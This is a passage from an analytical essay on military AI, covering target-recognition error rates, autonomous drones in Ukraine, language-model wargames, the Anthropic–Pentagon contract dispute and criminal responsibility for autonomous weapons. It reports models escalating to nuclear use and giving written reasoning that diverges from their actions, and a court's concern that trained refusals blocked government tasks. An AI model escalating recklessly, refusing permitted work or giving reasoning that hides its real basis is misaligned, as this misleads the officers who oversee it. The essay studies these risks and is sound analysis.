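| 500 | 98% | 95% |

The bottom row might describe an armoured column on an empty road, and the top row a town. A commander who learned to trust the system on the road would be seriously mistaken to trust it as much in the town, even though the software was the same. For nine in ten flags to be correct in the town, developers would have to cut false flags to about one per 1,000 objects, and demonstrating a rate that low takes a great many tests.

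Confidence scores become unreliable in the same way. Suppose developers calibrated a model on a test set in which half the objects were military, and it gives an object a score of 0.9. In the test set, that score meant odds of 9 to 1 that the object was military. In the town the starting odds are 10 to 990, so the odds after seeing the image are 9 × 10/990, or 1 to 11. The chance that the object is military is about 8 per cent, though the display still shows 90 per cent. This happens even if the tanks and cars look just as they did in the test set.

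An independent second check can remove many false detections. A person studying the live video can provide such a check if they have time and do not simply defer to the box the system draws around a suspected target.

### Machine vision on Ukrainian drones

The simpler machine-vision systems in the war in Ukraine avoid much of this problem because a person picks the target. A pilot flies a first-person-view (FPV) drone by watching live video from its camera, and jamming often breaks the video link before impact. With "last-mile targeting", as the Kyiv Independent describes it, the pilot selects an object on the screen while the video still works, and the drone keeps heading for it after the link fails. Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians* puts this final stretch at 100 to 1,000 metres.

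In a typical design, the software stores the patch of the image that the pilot selected, finds the closest match in each new frame and steers to keep it centred. It need not recognise the object, so if the pilot selects an ambulance, the drone will fly into it. The software typically fails by losing its lock on the target or shifting it to something similar nearby. Another Euromaidan Press article quotes a complaint that the software copes badly with vehicles moving over uneven ground. It also quotes Vitaliy Goncharuk, a former chairman of Ukraine's Artificial Intelligence Committee, who thinks Russia did better by attaching fibre-optic cables to its drones, since AI targeting often failed in unusual cases.

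More capable systems also recognise targets. The fullest account is *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and based on dozens of interviews. It reports that recognition range had grown from 300 metres to about one kilometre in combat and two kilometres in ideal conditions. Companies train small models on small datasets, partly because cheap onboard chips cannot run large ones and partly because small models are quick to retrain. They use footage from their own operations and from social media. Military authorities also select relevant material from the defence ministry's larger collection and let companies train on it inside a protected environment.

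CSIS writes that recognition models need continuous updates from real-world data because the enemy keeps changing its methods of evasion. No regular update schedule appears to be public. The pace probably depends on when the enemy adopts a new method and how quickly someone can label enough footage of it. Until the update arrives, the drones run on a model trained on footage from before the change.

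### Drones said to have chosen their own targets

When CSIS published its study, Ukrainian practice was to leave decisions to attack to people. The division between human and machine decisions has since become less clear. *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026), an LB.ua interview on drone autonomy, reports that a Ukrainian brigade uses Bumblebee drones, which can work with or without a pilot. It also reports that a Russian Molniya drone struck a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, killing three people, and that analysis of the wreckage showed the drone had chosen its target itself. According to Katola's *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (2026), Ukrainian investigators found an Nvidia computing module in the wreckage, with object-recognition code that was unencrypted and still readable.

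Wreckage of this kind is good evidence of what the drone could do, but weaker evidence of what happened on that flight. A drone that can select targets may also accept one from an operator, and only a record of the flight could show which happened. The account also comes from one side in the war, though it fits a wider pattern. AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, an investigation from November 2026, says Ukrainian intelligence has reported Russian drones and cruise missiles that can search for and select objects to attack.

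The evidence about the Kargu-2 in Libya, for years the most famous case, is weaker. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish drone with an explosive charge. In March 2021 a United Nations panel of experts reported that drones had hunted down retreating fighters of the commander Khalifa Haftar in 2020. The panel named the Kargu-2 as an example of the autonomous weapons involved, and wrote that these weapons could attack without a data link to an operator. Headlines about the first killing by an autonomous weapon went well beyond the panel's report. The Kargu-2's presence in Libya is well established, but nobody has shown publicly that one selected and attacked a target there without human approval, or that one killed anybody. The manufacturer, STM, has said that an operator has to authorise an attack.

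### Whether a heat map would have caught the errors

Explanation tools are supposed to let people find such mistakes. The usual tool for images is a heat map, which colours the regions that contributed most to the label. Grad-CAM, a widely used method, produces the map by calculating how strongly the score for a label responds to the features the network detected in each region.

In the Air Force test, a heat map that highlighted a road or a shadow would have given an operator good reason to distrust the label. But a network can also mislabel an object while relying on the right part of the image, and the heat map then looks reassuring. A map that neatly covers a missile does not show that the network was never trained on images of missiles from above. Nobody published heat maps from the test, so it is unclear which of these would have happened.

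The tool is of little use to an operator when the detector misses a target. If the detector never flags a camouflaged vehicle, it draws no box, and nobody has a reason to request a map. A false alarm gives the operator something to inspect, but an operator who has time to study a map also has time to study the picture, and a person will usually recognise a harvester without help. Once jamming has cut the link to a drone, the tool cannot show an operator anything.

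In the Zaporizhzhia case, investigators could read the recognition code. Such code may show which classes of object the developers set the software to detect. It would not by itself explain why the network matched something at a petrol station to one of those classes, because the match depends on the network's parameters.

Heat maps are more useful to developers, who can look for patterns in many errors before deployment. Alblas and colleagues still find them labour-intensive, because somebody has to inspect many images and interpret each coloured region. They tried an alternative in which a second model groups test pictures by their surroundings and describes each group in words. If most errors fell in a group described as "snow, trees", a commander could receive a usable warning. The method picked out artificial disturbances that the team had added to photographs of dogs. On military pictures,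 the descriptions of different groups overlapped, and the researchers concluded that the method could not yet replace manual checking. A warning about snow would make the system more predictable without explaining any single label, and someone planning an attack may find that more useful than an explanation.

### The comparison with tired soldiers

The case for machine recognition rests on comparing it with people, who also make mistakes. A drone pilot at the end of a long shift may mistake a tractor for a gun. CSIS argues that automatic recognition reduces the effects of fatigue, stress and uneven skill, and that it counters decoys and camouflage that fool people. A soldier quoted in *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* (Kuzakov and Martyshchenko, 2026) says the AI can pick out a target a kilometre away that the operator may not see.

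The most impressive results are for guidance. CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from between 10 and 20 per cent to between 70 and 80 per cent, and that one or two drones are now often enough where eight or nine were needed before. These claims are consistent, since a unit needs nearly seven drones per hit on average at a success rate of 15 per cent, and 1.3 at 75 per cent. This is strong evidence that software flies the last stretch better than a pilot with a jammed link. But the hit rate measures only whether the drone reached the object someone had aimed it at, so hitting a lorry that was chosen by mistake still counts as a success.

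The evidence on recognition accuracy is mixed and rather old. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that an early algorithm from Maven, the US military's programme for analysing imagery, was about 80 per cent accurate a week after combat trials began. Air Force Times, citing Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, reports accuracy of about 60 per cent for Maven, falling below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility, and 84 per cent for human analysts. Models have improved a great deal since 2024, so the gap may have closed. The analysts may also have been better rested than a drone pilot in a trench, so a fair test would compare the software with a pilot on the same images at the end of the same night.

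Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of targets because of camouflage. This contradicts CSIS's claim about camouflage, unless the models differed in how recently they had been trained on that kind of camouflage. Matviyuk recommends automatic targeting for large offensives against targets in the open, and says that at his company an operator always orders the strike.

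A machine can probably recognize targets better than an exhausted soldier when the scene resembles its training data, and in those conditions it could spare civilians. But while tired soldiers make different mistakes on different nights, and a colleague may notice them, ten thousand drones running the same model will tend to make the same mistake when they meet unfamiliar conditions, such as the first snow.

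## Language models in military planning

Unlike a target recogniser, which chooses from a fixed list of labels, a large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, can answer almost any question in ordinary prose. A headquarters can ask it to summarise intelligence, compare plans or suggest what to attack first. In that role the model is a decision-support system, not an autonomous weapon. The treaty text under discussion in Geneva does not cover such systems, although an error in a summary can lead to a mistaken strike, as a wrong label can.

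### How language models reached military staffs

Armed forces mostly got these models from commercial suppliers. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude, the main product of the company Anthropic, since 2024. In March 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. That July it signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The terms allowed uses such as analysing foreign intelligence and conducting offensive cyber operations.

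The Department also runs its own platform for language models, GenAI.mil, which had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026, according to Nextgov's *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users* (2026). Most of them probably use it for office work. But a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) links Claude to "various military operations" from 2024 onwards. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* reports the military's statement that humans make the final decisions. "Advanced AI tools" could mean image recognition as well as language models, so the phrase is little evidence of how the military chose its targets.

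A language model writes by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. The software picks a token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Developers first train the model to continue an enormous body of existing text, then train it further on ratings of its answers.

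Even a model that is frozen after training can answer the same question differently on different days, and a small change of wording can also alter its answer. Testing is also harder than it is for a recogniser. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 possible ten-token answers, and testers can examine very few of them.

### What a human approval controls

An officer who approves a model's recommendation usually sees only a summary of the hundreds of reports behind it. The officer can check a sentence in the summary against its source, but omissions are much harder to catch because finding them means reading the reports, which is the work the model was supposed to save.

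Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This often improves the answer, but the model generates the reasoning the same way it generates the answer, and the reasoning may not describe the calculation that produced the recommendation. For example, a model may recommend a plan because of the order of the options in the prompt, but cite supply lines as the reason. An officer can check that reason to see whether the plan is defensible, but the check won't show whether the model would recommend the same plan if the options were reordered.

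Time pressure makes the problem worse. If software raises the number of recommendations reaching an officer in an eight-hour shift from 10 to 100, the time available for each falls from 48 minutes to less than 5. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 recommendations are wrong. An officer who studies the evidence and catches 80 per cent of the errors still approves 10 wrong recommendations. If haste and automation bias reduce the share caught to 20 per cent, the officer approves 40.

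The ICRC warns that decision-support systems can increase the speed and scale of errors and contribute to unintended escalation. It also says a model could benefit civilians by gathering public information about where they are or suggesting a less destructive way to attack. Its 16 preliminary recommendations include training users about automation bias, giving them a real ability to challenge outputs, and reviewing operations afterwards. It wants states to keep AI out of nuclear command and control.

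### The first wargame experiments

Researchers have used wargames to study what language models do in a crisis. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) simulated eight fictional countries. In each simulation, copies of a single model played all eight. The models tested were GPT-4, a version of GPT-4 without its later safety training, GPT-3.5, Claude 2 and Llama 2. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons.

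Prompts strongly affect such results. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two simple, non-technical changes to an earlier wargame design substantially reduced escalation. Careful users may therefore be able to limit escalation, but a careless change could increase it without the user noticing.

### Payne's nuclear crisis games

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely modelled on those of the Cold War. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played once against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Twelve games had a deadline in the scenario, and the other nine could run for up to 40 turns.

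On every turn, both models assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. They picked actions from 30 verbal descriptions that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored these on a scale up to 1,000, which the models did not see. Occasionally the program replaced a model's choice with a more violent action to imitate an accident, and the opponent could not tell.

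Both sides sent nuclear signals, such as alerts and threats, in 95 per cent of the games. The table shows how often each model crossed the higher thresholds in its 14 appearances. A model's game against its own copy counts as two appearances. The counts are calculated from Payne's percentages.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use or higher | Strategic nuclear threat or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
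| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 (86%) | 9 (64%) | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 (79%) | 4 (29%) | 1 (7%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 (64%) | 5 (36%) | 2 (14%) |

The column for tactical use may overstate how often models fired a tactical weapon. Payne's scale ranks threatening a strategic attack above using a tactical weapon, so a model that went straight to the threat would be counted in the columns for both. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war only because accidents escalated two of its less severe choices. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once, by the fourth turn of a scenario about fear of a first strike. Claude never reached it in 14 appearances, but by the 3/n rule, that record is compatible with a true rate of up to about one in five.

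No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering, even when losing badly. The mildest action any model took was returning to the starting position, which made up 6.9 per cent of choices.

The effect of deadlines matters more than the totals for predicting a model's behaviour. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in one of six appearances and lost all four games against other models. With a deadline, it crossed the threshold every time and won six of eight games. Military staff who had tested it only without deadlines would have expected restraint, and might then have used it in a crisis with an ultimatum. Payne concedes that the deadline games also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

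The games also show that a model's written reasoning can be a poor guide to its next action. In one turn Claude wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation" and then threatened a strategic nuclear strike. GPT-5.2 described a nuclear campaign as "controlled" and "strictly limited to military targets" shortly before an accident turned it into all-out war. An officer who read only that description could have thought the plan was cautious.

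Payne judges some of the models' forecasts more harshly than the results justify. He counts Gemini's failure to foresee GPT-5.2's all-out attack in the first-strike scenario as a serious misjudgement. But Gemini's forecast of a nuclear threat was nearly right, because GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning, which an accident then escalated to an attack.

These experiments are weak evidence about real military use. The models played heads of state who could order a launch, whereas a model on a military staff would advise people who can ignore it. The models were also trying to win a game and faced no consequences outside it, and Payne's scenario gave one of the powers leaders who were inclined to take risks. He did not run the same scenarios with human players for comparison, but he cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues that found models significantly more aggressive than national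 security experts in a simulated US–China crisis. The games do show that a model's behaviour can change drastically with the framing of a problem. This should worry planners however often models would really choose nuclear weapons, because planners cannot test every framing in advance.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The best-known attempt to limit military use of a language model came from Anthropic, the supplier of Claude. Its terms for the Department of Defense had always excluded using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed officials to put an "any lawful use" clause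 into every contract for AI services.

Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was mainly about reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Department that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how serious a mistake could be. He wrote that the company based its proposals on its knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". This argument would no longer apply if the models became reliable enough. But Anthropic also said that dropping the limits would contradict its values, so better test results alone might not have ended its objection.

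At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called the concerns "understandable" but said that none of the Department's many other suppliers had raised them or would ever hold a veto over the Department. He gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or possibly use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

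Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. Government lawyers later took a narrower position, telling the court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Department, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws.

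In a four-page memo justifying the designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a war, and that the model could "drift" as the company introduced new data. The dispute was partly about whether Claude was a frozen model. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that a deployed Claude model cannot change on its own and that the company cannot access it or shut it down. To update Claude, Anthropic trains a new model, which the Department and its cloud providers test before approving it. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

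### Two rulings that point in opposite directions

On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California struck down the designation under one of the two laws. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had not given the company a proper chance to respond beforehand. The Department could still buy AI from other suppliers. Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

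Four weeks later, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas had said, "You still have this concern that the model is still unpredictable," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In the majority opinion, he cited the possibility that "overly constrained AI models" would shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail.

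The majority read the law's definition of a supply chain risk as not requiring bad intent. The law covers actions that "manipulate" a system in order to "deny" its operation, and the majority took "deny" to mean declining to allow something. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes the majority's conclusion that what matters is "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, read the law as aimed at deliberate and deceptive subversion. She objected that the majority's reading makes a contractor a risk merely for being willing to enforce terms that the Department finds too restrictive.

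Distinguishing contractual limits from trained refusals makes the rulings easier to understand. The ban on autonomous warfare was purely contractual, so Claude Gov would keep working if somebody broke it. But developers also train models to decline certain requests, and a model's parameters determine which ones it declines. The D.C. Circuit noted that built-in restrictions had more than once blocked tasks that government users wanted (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). In one known case, a health agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

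Katsas's worry is therefore reasonable for trained refusals, which can be as hard to foresee as any other learned behaviour, but it is a poor reason to object to a clause about autonomous weapons. Removing the clause would not have made Claude's refusals more predictable, and unpredictability supports Anthropic's view that Claude should not select targets alone at least as much as it supports the objection.

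Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In late November the request still appeared undecided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. Meanwhile, the surviving designation keeps Claude out of the Department's supply chain. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) predicted that the government would also appeal against Lin's ruling.

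### Supplier contracts as a form of regulation

Anthropic's terms had advantages as regulation. They took effect once the Department's platform partners agreed to them, without a vote in Congress or consensus among 128 states. They covered specific uses of one product, and the company that wrote them knew more about how that product fails than most legislators or diplomats do. They also applied to decision-support software, which the Geneva text would not cover.

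Anthropic could not see the Department's prompts or block a forbidden use, so compliance with the terms depended on the Department's honesty. The terms were also ambiguous in some cases. "Lethal autonomous warfare" presumably covers a model that selects and attacks targets without human approval, but it is less clear whether it covers one that ranks targets for an officer who approves each of them in seconds.

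The two sides had already clashed over Claude's use in a real operation. Michael complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned that use, while Lin found it undisputed that Amodei had told the Department he had no objection. Michael also said that Anthropic had offered to consider exceptions if the Department called in real time, which would be impractical for a commander in the middle of an attack. The public knows about this mostly because the parties went to court. Until then, much of the argument over what the US military could do with a language model was in private emails and contract drafts.

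A customer can also avoid a supplier's terms by switching suppliers. OpenAI, one of Anthropic's main competitors, announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Amodei told his staff that the safeguards in that agreement were "safety theater". Whether or not he was right, a restriction that only one company insists on mainly affects which company gets the contract. Hegseth's January instruction would remove such restrictions from every supplier's contract, leaving existing law and the Department's directive on autonomous weapons as the limits.

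Some critics think companies should not be setting these limits. The America First Policy Institute argued in the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public. It added that a supplier's power to withhold or restrict a critical technology creates a risk even if the supplier never intends sabotage. This is a strong argument against letting a company intervene during an operation, but a weaker one against a company that states its conditions before the sale, as Anthropic did, and offers to help the customer move to another product if they are unacceptable. The lack of public accountability should also trouble people who like Anthropic's limits, because a new chief executive could drop them without asking anyone outside the company.

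The D.C. Circuit's ruling makes such terms riskier to propose. CCIA, a technology trade association that joined a brief supporting Anthropic, argues that the ruling treats openly stated licensing terms like hostile acts. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. If the ruling stands, a supplier that doubts its model's reliability has good reason to keep quiet or stay out of military work, and neither would give the Department better information about the model.

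Contracts could still be useful if the Department wanted them to be. The January instruction shows that one memo can set the terms of every AI contract it signs. A defence secretary could use the same power to require suppliers to disclose known failures, keep logs and give notice before replacing a model, though a successor could cancel those requirements just as quickly.

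## Who is responsible when a learning weapon kills unlawfully

A contract can require a supplier to disclose a model's known failures, but it does not determine who is responsible for the deaths those failures cause. For most weapons the answer is familiar. A gunner who deliberately shells a hospital commits a war crime, and so does the officer who ordered it. But some philosophers and lawyers expect learning weapons to cause unlawful deaths for which nobody deserves blame, a problem they call the responsibility gap. If this gap exists, it is a reason to ban such weapons, and it might remain one even if they killed fewer civilians than human soldiers do.

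### Matthias on machines that learn

The term comes from *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004), which is mostly about civilian machines. The paper starts from two ordinary conditions for blaming people, that they knew the relevant facts and that they had enough control to act differently. The manual for an ordinary machine provides for both by setting out what the machine will do, so an operator who follows it accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, someone who burns down a house with a candle is to blame for the fire, but the candle's maker is to blame if the candle explodes.

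Learning undermines this arrangement because nobody can write a manual for behaviour the machine has yet to learn. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that photographs the ground it crosses, records how difficult the crossing was, and uses these records to choose its route. When it falls into a hole, the operator has given no command that sent it there, and the programmer can say that the algorithm was sound and that the rover relied on data it gathered on Mars. In another example, a lift that adapts to traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour. Its manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will approach the best possible average, but could not have predicted that particular wait. Matthias concludes that blaming the machine's makers or operators for such events would be unjust, since neither had enough knowledge or control. He also rejects statistical assurances,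 because even if 97 per cent of lifts run within 1 per cent of their optimum, any one of them could still make an error.

The argument is strongest for systems that keep learning while in use. Matthias describes reinforcement learning as taking place in the machine's final environment, where the machine cannot find better behaviour without making errors. The air-combat agents described earlier learned in simulators instead. Developers who freeze a model before release regain some knowledge and control, because they can decline to release a version that tests badly. The responsibility gap then shrinks to the failures that careful testing would miss.

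Matthias thought that giving up learning machines was unrealistic and that morality and law would have to adapt, so he did not call for a ban. When a rover is lost through nobody's fault, society bears the cost, but having nobody at fault is much harder to accept when a machine has killed someone.

### Sparrow's surrendering soldiers

*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) presents a hypothetical case in which an aircraft controlled by artificial intelligence bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. Sparrow stipulates that nothing malfunctioned. The machine understood the situation and had reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or that the killings would frighten other soldiers. A human who did this would face a war crimes charge.

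Sparrow agrees that the programmers are responsible if they were negligent. But they may have warned the buyer that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, and then whoever uses it accepts that risk. If the weapon learns from experience, it may also make choices that its programmers did not predict or encourage. Sparrow compares blaming them for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

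Armed forces prefer to hold the commander responsible, as they do with artillery. An officer who orders a barrage accepts that some shells will land off target. Sparrow objects that an autonomous weapon, unlike a shell, chooses what to hit. The more autonomously a weapon chooses its targets, the less the commander's orders determine them, and the less fair it is to punish the commander.

The remaining candidate is the machine itself, but Sparrow argues that punishment requires an offender who can suffer, and whose suffering would make people feel they had done wrong if the offender turned out to be innocent. No existing machine comes close to meeting this condition. If one ever did, its destruction would matter morally as a soldier's death does, so sending it to war in a soldier's place would defeat the purpose of replacing soldiers with machines.

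Sparrow holds that a just war requires someone to be answerable for the deaths in it, because otherwise an army treats its enemies like vermin. An army could designate the commander as responsible, but he thinks this would be unfair to the commander. He concludes that using such weapons is unethical, which is a moral argument for a ban. Campaigners have made a related legal argument. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) argues that neither criminal nor civil law guarantees adequate accountability for the people involved in using fully autonomous weapons.

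Sparrow's argument covers fewer weapons than people often assume. He writes that if autonomy only means that a weapon's actions are hard to predict, the comparison with artillery "may be close enough". Suppose a drone bombs surrendering soldiers because its recogniser cannot tell a raised rifle from a raised white flag. That drone has no reasons or ends of its own in Sparrow's sense. His argument therefore implies that the commander is responsible when the learning weapons known in 2026 kill unlawfully. Matthias's argument is about lifts, but it is more relevant to these weapons because it requires only unpredictability.

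Sparrow also saw that keeping a person in charge of the final decision does not fully solve the problem. A fighter pilot who fires at an icon that software has marked as hostile relies on the software's classification, and an officer who approves a language model's recommendation relies on the model in the same way.

### The commander who accepts the risk

The most direct reply is that a commander who launches an unpredictable weapon knows it is unpredictable. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) applies this to Sparrow's case. It argues that the commander could have left the weapon off, which satisfies the control condition, and could have foreseen that an autonomous system might make errors.

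Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, reach a similar conclusion using Sparrow's own comparison with child soldiers. Sparrow thinks that children, like advanced weapons, can be too independent for their commanders to control but not developed enough to bear responsibility. Simpson and Müller answer that responsibility for killings by the child soldiers of the Lord's Resistance Army clearly lies with Joseph Kony, the group's leader, and with the adults who helped him arm the children. They argue that entrusting a dangerous task to someone not competent to do it is negligent, like handing a learner driver the car keys and walking away.

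The reply works when the risk was unreasonable. But every weapon and every soldier might go wrong, so knowing that errors are possible cannot be enough for blame. It would be reckless for an officer to let the program from the 2021 Air Force test, which was usually wrong, choose targets in a town. An officer whose thoroughly tested drone fails in the winter's first snow may not be reckless, if nobody had reason to expect the failure. *Warfare* (2026) similarly concedes that, although the operator may be a better candidate for blame than the machine, the argument for a responsibility gap is strongest when the machine does something unpredictable.

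### What a criminal court would need to prove

A court must establish that the launch caused the deaths. As Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) explains, it must also decide whether the deaths are legally attributable to the accused, which depends on the accused's state of mind.

Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, requires "intent and knowledge" unless another provision sets a different standard (Public.Law, *Rome Statute*). For a consequence such as civilian deaths, the accused must mean to cause it or be "aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events". This is stricter than recklessness, which involves awareness only that the consequence may occur.

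Judges have disagreed about how strict Article 30 is. In 2007, in the case against the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga, a chamber held that it includes *dolus eventualis*, a concept close to recklessness in which a person foresees a possible result and accepts it. Badar's *Some Reflections on Article 30 of the Rome Statute* recounts that in 2008 the chamber in the case against Germain Katanga and Mathieu Ngudjolo Chui refrained from relying on that concept. Later decisions have generally rejected it, so recklessness probably does not suffice under Article 30.

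Large numbers complicate this. Suppose a commander knows that a drone wrongly attacks civilians on 1 flight in 100. On a single flight, an error is unlikely. Over 300 flights, if errors are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95 per cent.

Whoever orders the whole campaign can therefore be nearly certain that the drone will attack civilians, without knowing when or where. A prosecutor might argue that this meets the "ordinary course of events" test. The defence would answer that the crime of attacking civilians requires intentionally directing an attack against them, and that some accidental deaths in war are lawful.

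Recklessness can be enough for a conviction under other rules. Additional Protocol I makes certain attacks crimes when committed "wilfully". *War Torts* (Crootof, 2016) cites the ICRC's commentary on the protocol, which counts recklessness, but not ordinary negligence, as wilful. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia took a similar view of killing. A judgment quoted by Case Matrix Network allows judges to infer intent from "the taking of an excessive risk which demonstrates recklessness". A national court that applies these rules could therefore convict an officer whom the International Criminal Court would acquit.

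The definitions also affect people who fail to intervene. The Asser Institute's *Failures to stop autonomous weapon systems as a war crime*, which presents work by the lawyer Marta Bo, gives the example of a weapon programmed to attack tanks that instead attacks a bus full of civilians. According to Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), a crime can apparently be committed by omission only if it requires a result, such as death. The protocol's crimes of unlawful attack require a result, but the Rome Statute's equivalents concern the conduct of the attack. Either way, the supervisor needs a working link to the weapon and enough time to intervene.

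Even a recklessness standard would miss many cases. The Asser Institute's *Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute* summarises Bo's argument that working with such machines changes what operators perceive and understand, so they often do not meet even the standard of *dolus eventualis*. An operator who trusts a display reading "tank, 94 per cent" may never consider that the object could be a bus, and so never accepts that risk. However, Bo's *Countering the Humans vs. AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) disputes the idea that there will always be gaps in accountability for mistakes in war.

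### Command responsibility and the duty to find out

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, superiors who ordered nothing are still liable if they had effective control over a subordinate, knew or had reason to know of the subordinate's crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. Crootof shows that this doctrine fits weapons badly. Software has no criminal intent, so there is no underlying crime for the superior to prevent. Nobody can punish the software, and it may act too fast for anyone to stop it. The doctrine still applies if a human subordinate commits a crime by launching the weapon recklessly.

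Proving the commander's knowledge is a further obstacle. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) considers the argument that a commander who knows a system's documented capabilities should have known what it would do, but finds the leading authority against it. In the appeal of the Croatian general Tihomir Blaškić, the Yugoslavia tribunal rejected a negligence standard and required that the superior have information putting him on notice of offences. Knowing of "any kind of risk, however low", was not enough. The tribunal was interpreting its own statute, whereas Article 28 of the Rome Statute uses the words "should have known" for military commanders. The International Criminal Court could therefore apply a lower standard of knowledge, but the prosecutor would still have to prove that someone under the commander committed a crime.

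States could make negligence a war crime, and according to Crootof, a few already do, including the Netherlands. She opposes a general rule of this kind because fatal accidents are so common in war that it would make nearly every commander a criminal. She also doubts that a rule only for autonomous weapons would last, since it is hard to explain why careless use of a drone is a crime if equally careless use of a howitzer is not.

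A duty to record and investigate would help without changing the definition of any crime. Commanders can be on notice of a failure only if somebody documented it and told them. After the first unexplained attack on a bus, an inquiry could establish which software version was running, what its tests had shown and what warnings the officer received. An officer who read the findings and launched the same version in similar conditions would struggle to plead ignorance. Later deaths could therefore lead to a conviction even if the first did not.

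Commanders' duty must include seeking information, because otherwise they could avoid responsibility by staying ignorant. The ICRC's commentary, as Crootof quotes it, already treats a failure to seek precise information as negligence that deserves at least disciplinary sanctions. Because discipline does not require proof of a war crime, it is a more realistic response to most accidents. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Dickinson (2018) takes the view that the importance of such administrative accountability has been overlooked.

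Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that someone could accept responsibility in advance in exchange for the prestige of high office. This partly answers Sparrow's complaint about unfairness, because the person agreed to it. But agreeing to take the blame does not establish the intent required for a criminal conviction, so the arrangement suits penalties such as resignation or dismissal better than prison.

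### Setting a tolerable failure rate

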